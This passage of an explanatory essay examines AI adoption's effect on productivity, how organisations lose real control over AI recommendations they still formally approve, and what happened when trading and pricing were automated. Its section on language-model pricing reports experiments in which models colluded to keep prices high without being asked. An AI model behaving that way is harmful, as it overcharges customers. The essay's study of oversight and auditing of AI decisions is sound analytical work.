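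*AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026) probably offers the best way to separate the effect of AI from that of good management. It uses data on more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the US, and predicts each European firm's adoption from the adoption rate of similar American firms. How well a company in Lyon is managed doesn't affect whether companies in Ohio buy AI, so good management in Lyon cannot produce the result. By this method, AI adoption raised output per worker by 4%, with no loss of jobs. The estimate could still be too high if something else, such as growing demand for their products, was helping the same kinds of firm on both continents.

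The 4% also overstates what a firm saves. The gain came from giving workers more capital, such as equipment and software, which the firm has to pay for. It was concentrated in medium and large firms, and the full gain depended on spending on data, software and training.

Randomised trials avoid the selection problem, but each covers only one company. Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, tested several uses of generative AI on millions of users and products at a large online retail platform. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3%, depending on how good the existing process was. The four uses that raised sales were together worth about $5 per consumer a year. The trials cannot show how many of the extra sales came from competing shops, or how many would remain once competitors added the same features.

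There is very little evidence on whether adopting AI helps firms survive. KSL's *If AI doesn't kill your company, it will make it stronger* reports on a study of US data from 2017 to 2021 by Kristina McElheran and co-authors. Manufacturers that adopted AI early became less productive at first, but those that got through the upheaval did better in the longer run. These findings are about factories before ChatGPT, and the longer-run gains leave out the adopters that failed. Nobody has yet shown that firms without generative AI are more likely to go out of business.

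### Why most executives see little effect

Nine in ten of the executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. A European Central Bank survey of about 6,000 firms also found no significant difference in productivity overall between firms that used AI and those that did not, although technology firms that used AI reported higher productivity, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). By contrast, the nearly 750 executives surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported productivity gains, which varied by sector.

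These results are hard to reconcile with a 4% gain. If 69% of firms use AI and only 10% have noticed any effect, about one user in seven has noticed one. For the average user to be 4% more productive, that seventh would need gains of about 28% if the rest gained nothing. More likely, many executives have overlooked small gains, or 4% is too high for the typical firm. Executives would easily miss a gain of 1% or 2% in a year when sales, prices and staff were all changing, though it would still matter to a business with thin margins.

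Another reason is that faster work does not always lead to more finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied this in software, where AI is strongest. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), they found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only one stage of making a product, and the stages that AI has not sped up, such as deciding what to build, limit how much gets released. Demand can also limit the gains. If developers release 30% more software but users want no more than before, each release gets a smaller audience on average, and a developer could need AI just to keep its share of users.

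### When everyone can buy the same advantage

AI can leave a firm's profits unchanged even when giving it up would reduce them. Suppose several lenders each spend $100 to make a loan and charge $105, for a profit of $5. One buys an AI system that lowers its cost to $98, including what it pays for the system, and its profit rises to $7. The others then buy the same system, and competition pushes the price of a loan down to $103. Each lender's profit is back to $5, and its executives could truthfully say in a survey that AI has made no difference to profits. But a lender without AI would still have costs of $100 and would make only $3.

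A 2% cost advantage has cut that lender's profit by 40%. If the lenders had started with a profit of $20 per loan, the same change would have cut it by only 10%. How much a firm loses by refusing AI therefore depends on how thin margins are and how quickly savings reach customers, as well as on how good AI is.

Some evidence suggests that savings reach customers. In Menkhoff's experiment, German firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors used it. But the heaviest AI users in the European Central Bank's survey expected to raise their prices by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users, perhaps because their products had improved or because their customers could not buy elsewhere. Customers can also get the savings by using AI to do the work themselves. Small businesses that frequently used AI told PYMNTS that it saved them the equivalent of 16%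 of revenue in outside help, but that they lost 7% of revenue to customers who now used AI instead of hiring them. Refusing to use AI would not bring those customers back, though 23% of the small businesses surveyed had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work.

The clearest winners so far are the suppliers. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run advanced AI, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026 and kept $65.3 billion, or 56%, as profit, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Before its stock market listing, Anthropic reported revenue of $33.2 billion over nine months and a gross margin of 85.5%, according to figures quoted in Messer's *Collective[i] cofounder* (2026). Gross margin subtracts the direct costs of providing a service but not the cost of research. Messer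 runs an AI company and wants readers to buy more AI, but the figures are Anthropic's.

Suppliers' profits do not measure how much other firms have gained. Much of Nvidia's revenue comes from technology companies building data centres for demand they expect later, so investors may be paying for benefits users have not yet had. Many customers also pay suppliers little. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 73% of the small business owners using AI paid nothing or less than $100 a month. If a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper as fast as Roodman and Bye found, suppliers can keep charging high prices only for their newest models. A firm that needs the newest model to match its rivals will share more of its gain with the supplier than a firm that can use last year's model.

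Firms may gain a more lasting advantage from resources that rivals cannot buy. Two lenders can subscribe to the same model, but one may have twenty years of clean repayment records and staff who know when the system tends to be wrong. For this reason, *How Organizations Use AI* suggests that generative AI could widen the differences between firms even when the models are broadly available. Most of the firms best placed to benefit were already ahead of their competitors.

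### What waiting costs now

The penalty for not adopting AI is probably largest for medium and large firms in software, and then in finance and professional services, because their rivals use AI most. Across the OECD, 57.3% of information and communications firms use it. Philip Lane of the European Central Bank has said that euro area firms that use AI intensively have had stronger revenue growth and higher margins. Digital Watch's *AI investment reshapes euro area markets and financial systems* notes that this advantage narrows when financial institutions are left out, so finance seems to account for some of it.

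If the estimate of 4% more output per worker is about right, and wages are 60% of a large firm's costs, a large firm that refuses AI would have costs roughly 2% higher than its rivals', before counting what the rivals spend on AI and whatever else they need to use it. That would hurt a firm with thin margins within a few years but would not ruin most firms. A small firm loses less by waiting, since smaller adopters have gained less and it can start with a chatbot for almost nothing. In UK construction, 13% of firms use AI, so a builder that doesn't use it competes mainly with other non-users.

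Waiting also has advantages. In Fortune's *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (2026), Ryan McManus, who advises boards on AI, recounts that Ford installed 900 AI-assisted inspection cameras and automated quality systems to replace veteran engineers, then had to rehire such engineers to train the systems. Ford's competitors could learn from this without spending anything. A latecomer also gets a better model for less money, but it cannot buy several years of organised data and trained staff, which Aldasoro and colleagues found adopters needed. A firm that expects to need AI eventually may therefore do well to start organising its data and training its staff early, but wait to buy the model.

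These estimates all concern adoption, and most of the firms studied used AI to help people who still made the decisions. The results therefore give little reason to think a firm would gain more by letting AI decide instead.

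## How can people lose control of decisions they still sign?

The imaginary lender's credit committee can reject any recommendation, but it follows them all. Its members need not be lazy or gullible to do this. Aghion and Tirole's mathematical model shows how a sensible manager checks a good adviser less and less, and how much control the manager gives up by doing so.

### Why a sensible manager stops checking

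In the model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent proposes one. At the lender, the principal is the committee and the agent is the AI system. The principal has probability *E* of learning enough to judge how good the available projects are, and *E* rises with her effort. The agent has probability *e* of learning the same.

A principal who can judge picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. One who cannot judge accepts the proposal, since her own guess would probably be worse. The agent therefore settles the decision whenever it can judge and she cannot:

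agent's real authority = (1 − *E*)*e*

Suppose *e* is 0.95, and the agent's choice is worth 90% of the principal's best option on average.

| Chance that the principal can judge (*E*) | Chance that the agent settles the decision | Average value to the principal, as a share of her best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 0.855 | 87% |

The agent settles about a fifth of the decisions in the top row and most of them in the bottom row, but the principal loses only about a tenth of the value between the two. If checking less saves her more than that, she is better off.

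A single decision also becomes less worth checking as the system becomes more reliable. The principal can accept the system's proposal and get 90% of the best option's value, or learn enough to judge it and get all of that value. If the best decision on a loan is worth $1,000, checking is worth $100. If the system improves until its choice is worth 99% of the best, checking is worth $10, and at 99.9% it is worth $1. A committee whose reviews cost $20 each would sensibly review every loan in the first case and none in the other two.

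Aghion and Tirole assume that the first bit of checking takes almost no effort, so in their basic model the principal always checks a little. Reading a loan file takes a minimum amount of effort, so the committee can stop checking completely.

The principal in the model also knows how good the agent's choices are, whereas in real life she learns this largely by checking. Suppose the committee stopped reading files when the system's choices were worth 99% as much as the best possible ones, and then a change in the economy cut that to 60%. Checking would now be worth $400 a loan, but nobody would be reading the files that showed it.

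### What makes checking harder

A larger number of files lowers *E* even if the committee works as hard as ever. If its members have time to judge 80 files a week, they can judge 80% of 100 files but only 10% of 800. Aghion and Tirole found that firms do best to overload their managers somewhat, because subordinates who expect a superior to overrule them put less work into their proposals.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, a project earns a steady income until something better replaces it, and the principal can delay the start to investigate. If an investigation takes a week on average and the agent's choice is worth 90% as much as the best one, then, ignoring interest, she should investigate only projects that will last more than nine weeks. For shorter projects, she would lose more income from the delay than she could expect to gain from a better choice. If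 the agent's choice were worth only half as much as the best, the threshold would fall to one week. A principal with a good adviser and a short deadline therefore has little reason to check. Machine trading and the approval of military targets allow much less time than loan decisions do.

Even a committee that reads carefully can have little control, because the system decides what reaches it. Park points out that organisations also use AI to sort incoming cases and condense long documents. Suppose the lender's system receives 200 applications and forwards 20, each with a one-page summary. The committee debates all 20 and rejects several, so its members feel in charge. But the system alone decided the other 180, and nobody on the committee knows what the summaries left out.

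Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to judge. In the model in *The Institutional Window* (2026), people gain skill by working through the AI's failures and lose it on cases that they leave to the AI. Their skill holds steady only if the share of cases they stay engaged in is at least

*h* = γ/(φπ + γ)

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from failures and γ is how fast unused skill fades. The paper estimates that radiologists would have to read more than nine scans in ten without decisive help from AI to keep their ability to read scans alone. If the share were exactly 90% and the AI then made half as many mistakes, it would rise to about 95%, because there would be fewer failures to learn from. People may also learn something by checking correct answers, which lowers the share but does not stop it rising as the AI improves, unless a correct answer teaches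 as much as a failure.

That is a calculation, not a measurement of radiologists, but there is some evidence of weaker skills among software developers who use AI. The blog post *ai / code review* cites a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI scored 17% lower on understanding, reading and debugging code. The gap was largest in debugging, a skill reviewers need to catch an AI system's mistakes.

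Not every lost skill matters. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The lender can safely forget how to type up a loan file, but if it forgets how to tell a good borrower from a bad one, it can no longer check whether its system still judges borrowers correctly.

### When going back costs too much

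The committee can lose control even if it knows exactly what the system is doing. Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who can reverse a decision after the agent has acted, but the reversal itself does damage. She reverses the decision only when leaving it in place would do more damage.

Suppose the lender's board dislikes the system's policy on restaurants. While the lender still employs its loan officers, returning to human decisions would cost $50,000, so the board would do it if the policy were losing more than that. Once the officers have left, the lender would have to hire and train new ones, and it would lose borrowers to faster competitors in the meantime. If that cost $1 million, the board would keep any policy that did less than $1 million of damage. The board has the same formal authority as before, but it would now keep many policies it dislikes and would once have reversed.

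The board also has less reason to investigate, because paying to find a $300,000 problem is pointless if fixing it would cost $1 million. Ford rehired veteran engineers after its automated inspection fell short of expectations, but rehiring gets harder as experienced people retire and firms stop training beginners.

### What it costs to keep reviewers alert

An organisation could decide that human review is worth paying for and still not get it. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) restates and extends the argument.

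Suppose it takes $5 worth of effort to read a loan file carefully, and a careful reader catches every mistake the AI makes. The lender can't tell whether its reviewers are reading or skimming, only whether each final decision was right, so it pays a bonus for every right one. Careful reading earns a reviewer an extra bonus only when the AI has made a mistake. If that happens in one file in ten, the bonus must be at least $50 to make reading worthwhile. If it happens in one file in 1,000, the bonus must be at least $5,000, and the lender has to pay it on nearly every file. Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on the accuracy of the final answers can solve this problem. A cleverer rule may make the cost rise more slowly, but it still grows without limit as the AI improves.

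Real reviewers also care about doing their job well, but Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* warns that professional norms alone will not keep them attentive when the AI rarely fails. Employers may respond by delaying the better system, choosing a less reliable one that keeps reviewers alert, or relying on AI entirely and accepting some failures. A lender whose rivals already use the better system would find it hard to choose either of the first two options.

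In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an earlier experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that found the same pattern in recruiters. Those with a better AI system spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with a worse system stayed more alert and became better at using it.

### Twice the code, half the scrutiny

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence from inside a company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

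The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using it with the change among coworkers whose use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Individual code changes also got larger, so developers were not just splitting up their work to meet the target.

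Human review did not keep up. The company was handling 3.1 times as many changes with 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes that people commented on still rose by about two thirds, because there were so many more changes overall, but the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

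This looks more like reviewers having too much work of every kind than trusting AI blindly. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the others, and they drew slightly more comments.

The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but a revert happens only when somebody notices a problem and undoes the whole change. The measure misses bugs that developers fix in other ways, and code that works today but nobody understands well enough to change later. It also can't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment had read it. The company adopted AI enthusiastically and had an unlimited budget for AI tools, so a typical firm might gain less.

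### How much Anthropic leaves to Claude

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

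At that rate, one engineer contributes as much code in a day as an engineer in 2024 did in nine working weeks. Nobody could review it all as closely as a person reads their own work, so Claude does some of the reviewing too. In ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, Krieger describes it as a "super tough grader" that points out security flaws and better ways to structure the code.

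These figures measure who writes the code, not who decides what to build. The prospectus does not define a contribution, so the 90% could refer to lines of code or to whole changes. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring control. It analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A board divides work in the same way when it sets the level of risk and leaves individual loans to others. But decisions about how to build a program can also influence what people later choose to build, because they determine which changes will be easy.

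Claude is also getting better at deciding what to do next. Anthropic tested it at difficult points in real research sessions, where a researcher had to choose the next step. Claude matched the researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The test measures how good Claude's suggestions are, not how often researchers let it choose. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, better suggestions give researchers less reason to work out the next step themselves.

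### Do people notice?

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of control in private life, using 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week of December 2025. AI classifiers rated each conversation for three risks: that it would distort the user's beliefs, that the user was leaving moral judgements to Claude, and that the user was handing over actions and decisions that depended on personal values.

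Severe cases of each were rare. The most common, severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in fewer than 1% of those about software. Some users asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and tell them when to send them, and appeared to send the messages word for word.

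The study also looked for evidence of actual harm. In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret over a message that no longer felt like theirs. The true figure is probably higher, since users who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so.

Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to the conversations with a moderate or severe risk. An organisation that judges its AI system by staff satisfaction could therefore miss a loss of control, or even reward it. Among rated conversations, the risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kinds of people who leave ratings may have changed.

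The study provides little evidence about companies. It examines individuals' conversations one at a time, so it can't detect when a committee has approved 500 recommendations in a row. It also doesn't count all deference as a loss, because people can follow advice and still get what they want.

### Managers have always relied on other people

A chief executive can sign contracts without reading them all and still keep control over the sales department. Aghion and Tirole distinguish a superior who accepts proposals because she cannot judge them from one who deliberately stays out of minor matters and steps in on important ones. The second superior also signs many things she hasn't examined, but she keeps control of what matters to her.

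AI systems are easier to supervise than people in some ways. A loan officer whose boss keeps overruling him may stop trying, which is why a boss in Aghion and Tirole's model sometimes gains by supervising less. An AI system doesn't get discouraged, so the lender can check it as often as its resources allow. The lender can also test it more cleanly than it ever could a loan officer, by submitting the same application twice, once for a restaurant and once for a bookshop, and seeing whether the answer changes.

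Checking one file can also be worth much more than the single-decision calculation implies, because the same system decides all the others. Suppose the lender handles 10,000 applications a month, a review costs $10, and the system makes a $5,000 mistake once in every 1,000 files. Reviewing every file would cost $100,000 a month to prevent $50,000 of losses. But if the committee reviewed 300 randomly chosen files a month, for $3,000, it would have a 26% chance each month of finding a mistake. On average, finding one would take about four months and cost $12,000. If the mistakes had a common cause that the supplier could fix, fixing it would save the lender $50,000 a month.

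Sampling is also cheap enough for firms to keep doing it under competition. It adds 30 cents to the cost of each application, compared with $10 for a full review, so a rival that does no checking gains very little. And a sample of 300 gives as much information about a million decisions as about 10,000, so control doesn't have to fall as volume rises.

The lender has to choose the sample well. If restaurants are 2% of its applicants, 300 random files will include only about six restaurants, too few to show a pattern, so it should pick extra files from each type of business. It should also include rejected applications, since a wrongful rejection never shows up as a bad debt. Sampling works worst for mistakes that are very rare and very costly, because the first one could ruin the lender before any reviewer found it.

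The problem of keeping reviewers attentive can also be solved. Yin and colleagues propose planting mistakes in the reviewers' files and paying a bonus for each one they catch. If 5% of files contain a planted mistake and the bonus is $100, a reviewer who catches them all earns an average of $5 per file, however rarely the AI itself fails. The lender must know the right answers to these files, and the planted mistakes must look like real ones. The method also can't train people to spot a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

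Another approach is to give people fewer decisions but leave those entirely to them. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy was to automate the confident cases and send the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. Showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases this way. This approach depends on the AI being less confident when it is likely to be wrong, so the lender would still need to check a sample of the confident cases.

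A second AI system can read every file, but it may miss the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the first system makes a mistake in one file in 100, and the second catches 90% of the mistakes it is able to detect. If it is able to detect all of them, one file in 1,000 still has a mistake. If it can't detect half of them, because both systems learned from similar data, about one file in 180 does. An AI reviewer from a different supplier might help, and so would a few people who can still judge the work themselves.

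### Telling good delegation from lost control

How often people overrule a system is, by itself, weak evidence of how much control they have. If a committee rejects one recommendation in 200, the system may be excellent or the members may not be paying attention. Aghion and Tirole saw a similar problem with counting how often superiors overrule their staff, since subordinates learn not to propose what the boss will reject. Planting mistakes among the recommendations can show which explanation is right. A committee that rejects few real recommendations is paying attention if it catches 90% of the planted mistakes, but is only signing what it receives if it catches 5%.

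A committee could pass that test and still be unable to change anything, so the board should also check whether lending changes when it changes its policy. It might decide, for example, to lend more to restaurants and less to property developers. The board is in control if the loans change accordingly within a few weeks, but it has lost control of its policy if the system keeps making the same loans or the staff can't tell whether the system has changed.

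The last thing to find out is how well the organization could manage without the system. For a month, the lender could have people decide a random tenth of its loans without seeing the AI's recommendations. This would show whether they still can, how much slower they are and whether their loans are any worse. The software company that He and colleagues studied can already make a rough estimate. To bring each reviewer's workload back to its early 2025 level, it would need about twice as many reviewers or half as many changes. That would be expensive but possible if enough of its engineers still understand the code.

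## What happened when trading and pricing were handed to algorithms?

Share traders and petrol stations handed decisions to software years before language models existed, so researchers have had time to measure the results. In trading, people can no longer follow individual decisions as they happen, but they still write the market's rules and can halt trading. A less expected result is that pricing software seems to weaken competition where every rival uses it.

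### The race to pick off old prices

Until the early 2000s, people handled most financial trades. Computers then took over and trading became cheaper, mostly in the first years. But a race for speed also began. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015) blamed this race on how exchanges process orders.

A market maker earns money by constantly offering both to buy and to sell, at slightly different prices. Suppose one is offering, at $100.00 each, shares in a fund that tracks the US stock market when prices jump and each share becomes worth $100.05. Everyone can see that the offer is out of date, so the market maker sends a message to cancel it while other firms send messages to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses nothing. Otherwise, a rival makes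 5 cents a share at its expense.

If ten equally fast firms react to the same information, and one of them is the market maker, its cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. It loses money the other nine times. To cover these losses, it widens the gap between its buying and selling prices, and investors pay the difference. Any of the ten could win more often with faster equipment, but once they all buy it, each is back to one chance in ten. To gain speed, firms have built microwave links between financial centres and bought property next to exchanges.

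Races between trading firms are hard to measure because ordinary market data leave out the orders that arrive too late. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to get the missing messages from the London Stock Exchange. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) analysed 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015. The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. These races made up about 22% of trading volume.

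The average race was worth only about £2, but Aquilina and colleagues estimated that races across the world's stock markets were worth about $5 billion a year in total, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The races cost an investor roughly £5 on a trade of £100,000, which is too little for most savers to worry about but adds up for large funds.

Six firms won 82% of the races. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the out-of-date offers that racers took, but took only 20% of them. Exchanges also have a stake in the races, because fast traders pay them for quick data feeds and for space beside the exchange's computers.

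Cramton and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a period such as a tenth of a second and process them together in an auction. A firm that was 10 millionths of a second faster than its rivals would then benefit only if news broke just before the deadline, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that ending the race would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. But they noted in 2021 that regulators had not broadly agreed on what to do, and that those who profit from the race have good reason to preserve it. Regulators could control the machines by changing the rules, so the race continues because of the people who gain from it.

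### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), the official account by staff of the US futures and share regulators, describes how several automated systems together caused the crash, each following its owners' instructions.

Investors were already nervous about Greece's debts when, at 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using human traders as well as algorithms that took account of price and time.

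High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, probably bought the first contracts and soon began reselling them. That raised the trading volume, so the fund's algorithm sold faster, even though few long-term investors were buying. At one point the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, for a net gain of only about 200 contracts.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's system automatically paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's algorithm kept selling until about 2:51.

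The prices of individual shares then collapsed for a different reason. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped them at different moments and left staff to decide whether to continue. Berman (2010), in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, an account by an SEC official who worked on the investigation, reports that firms could not tell whether they were seeing real prices or faulty data, so many of them pulled out. Procter & Gamble shares were down 23%, and a minute later 36%, because nobody would spend about $25 million on them at the first discount. Some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

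Within months the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in any S&P 500 share that moved by 10% or more in five minutes. The rule was later extended to more shares, and by October 2010 it had paused trading in about a dozen. By then the industry generally favoured fixed limits on price moves, which would block absurd trades without always stopping the market. Berman warned that such limits treat the symptom but not necessarily the cause.

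No person could have understood the crash in time to stop it. The five-second pause worked because people at the exchange, who no longer controlled individual trades, still set the rules and had decided beforehand what should trigger a pause.

It also mattered that everyone stopped trading together. A firm that withdraws alone loses business and leaves fewer buyers for everyone else, whereas a market-wide pause puts no firm behind its rivals. But regulators could stop the market much faster than they could understand it. Berman's colleagues needed three months to assemble the share-trading data for an event that lasted less than half an hour.

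### When both petrol stations use software

Faster reactions made traders compete harder, but they can weaken price competition between shops. Suppose two neighbouring petrol stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a profit of 10 cents a litre, so each makes €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes 500 litres an hour from the other, it makes €120 an hour. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the first station earns an extra €200 in total. But if the rival's software matches the cut within minutes, the first station makes only €80 an hour, less than if it had kept its original price.

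Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for this effect at German petrol stations from 2016 to 2018. They could not see which stations used pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how often a station changed its prices, by how much, and how quickly it responded to rivals. Most of these changes came in mid-2017, around the time the software became widely available. To reduce the risk of mistaking better management for an effect of the software, they predicted each station's adoption from how common adoption was across its brand.

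Where a postcode had two petrol stations and both adopted the pricing software, their profit margins rose by about 38%, or 3.2 cents a litre. Margins did not change where only one of the two adopted it, or where the adopter had no local competitor. In the published version (2024), Assad and colleagues found that margins in markets with three stations also rose only if all three adopted the software.

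The timing suggests that the software learned not to compete. Margins began to rise about a year after both stations had adopted it. The stations also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. German law may have made this easier. It requires stations to report every price change at once, which was meant to help drivers find cheap petrol but also allows software to track every competitor's prices. The study's main weakness is that adoption is inferred, and nobody knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same product.

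In the layoff trap, each firm's automation hurts its rivals, but here the second station to adopt the software raised profits for both, at drivers' expense. A station that adopted alone gained no advantage in margins, though it may have sold more petrol. Managers seem to have been willing to give up control over prices. According to Clark and Ershov (2023), who co-wrote the study, developers say that most customers let the software run without human intervention.

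Prices can also rise without anything resembling collusion. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) show mathematically that all firms can end up charging more even if only one has faster software. A slower firm has less reason to cut its price when it knows a faster rival will respond before many customers have switched.

### Language models that set prices

Older pricing algorithms needed long and costly training, so some economists doubted that they would collude in practice. Language models come already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two of them in a simulated market and told each to maximise its firm's long-run profit. The instructions did not suggest cooperating, and the models could communicate only through their prices. They soon charged well above the competitive level. An August 2026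 revision of the paper reports the same result with OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When they instead repeated that long-run profit was the goal, the firms earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. Fish and colleagues also rewound the simulation and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then set substantially higher prices, which is good evidence that the reasoning affected the price.

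The choice of model matters too. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four firms, using the cheapest model from each of four suppliers. Lee measured collusion by how much of the possible gain from it the firms obtained:

share of gain = (profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Competitive profit was about 0.08 per firm in each round, and monopoly profit was about 0.20. Four firms using Claude captured 79% of the difference, so each made about 0.18. The share was 72% with Google's Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Firms using GPT captured none of it because their prices drifted so high that they lost too many customers. Mixing models did not reliably restore competition. A manager who chooses an AI supplier for its low price could therefore be deciding, without knowing it, whether the firm competes.

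How a firm sets up the model can matter just as much, and an inspector who read only the instructions would miss it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) simulated sellers of identical products, a market in which most ordinary learning algorithms end up charging little more than cost. Language models that saw their rivals' past prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Models that worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other.

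These experiments show that models can avoid competing without anyone asking them to, but not how often this happens in real markets, where new sellers can enter and customers can bargain.

### The cases over rent-setting software

The best-known US cases concern RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Tenants alleged that landlords gave RealPage private information about their rents and empty flats, then used its recommendations to charge more than competition would have allowed. On 15 October 2026 a federal court gave final approval to settlements worth $359.9 million with 41 landlords and property managers, according to IBTimes UK's *Paid Rent Between 2018 and 2025?*. The companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not ruled on the allegations. Payments to tenants will depend on estimated overcharges of 2% to 13%, and legal costs will take more than a third of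 the money.

Claims continue against RealPage and the landlords that did not settle. A legal expert quoted in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) called the settlement "not the final word necessarily". RealPage has separately settled with the US Justice Department. WSOC-TV's *RealPage settles with DOJ over rent pricing scheme; NC case still active* reports that the company may no longer use confidential data from other landlords to help set rents and did not have to admit wrongdoing.

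That remedy would not have helped German drivers, because petrol prices are public. Clark and Ershov point out that in most countries a firm does not break competition law by independently adopting pricing software, even if high prices follow, because the law focuses on communication between competitors. But firms cannot just blame the software. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official quoted by Fish and colleagues, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

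### Why people could stop the stock market

Traders delegated more completely than the lender's committee has, since nobody can approve a decision that takes a few millionths of a second. People could still halt the market because every trade passed through an exchange, falling prices showed at once that something was wrong, and the exchange could stop everyone for five seconds at almost no cost. It could even undo the worst trades that evening. Few other industries have all of these advantages:

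| | Share trading | German petrol | Business loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see all the decisions | Exchanges | A government unit that receives every price | Nobody |
| How soon harm shows | Seconds in a crash | A year or more | Years, and never for many wrongful rejections |
| Who can stop everyone quickly | Exchanges and regulators | Nobody | A regulator, but firms would go without credit |
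| What can be undone | Trades, on the same day | Very little | Bad loans only in part |

Even in share trading, these advantages helped much more against a sudden crash than against the race for speed, whose cost is spread over millions of trades.

An AI supplier could play part of the exchange's role in other industries. If a thousand lenders used one model, its supplier might notice a fault that no single lender could see, and could switch the model off for all of them. But that decision would rest with a company that earns money by keeping the model running. Lenders that used another supplier could also keep lending and take business from those that had stopped.

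## How much have armed forces handed to AI, and what pushes them?

The case for letting AI systems decide is strongest in war, because an army that stops to think gives its enemy time and nobody has the authority to halt both sides. A stock exchange, by contrast, can halt every trader at once, so nobody loses by stopping.

### Why war favours delegation

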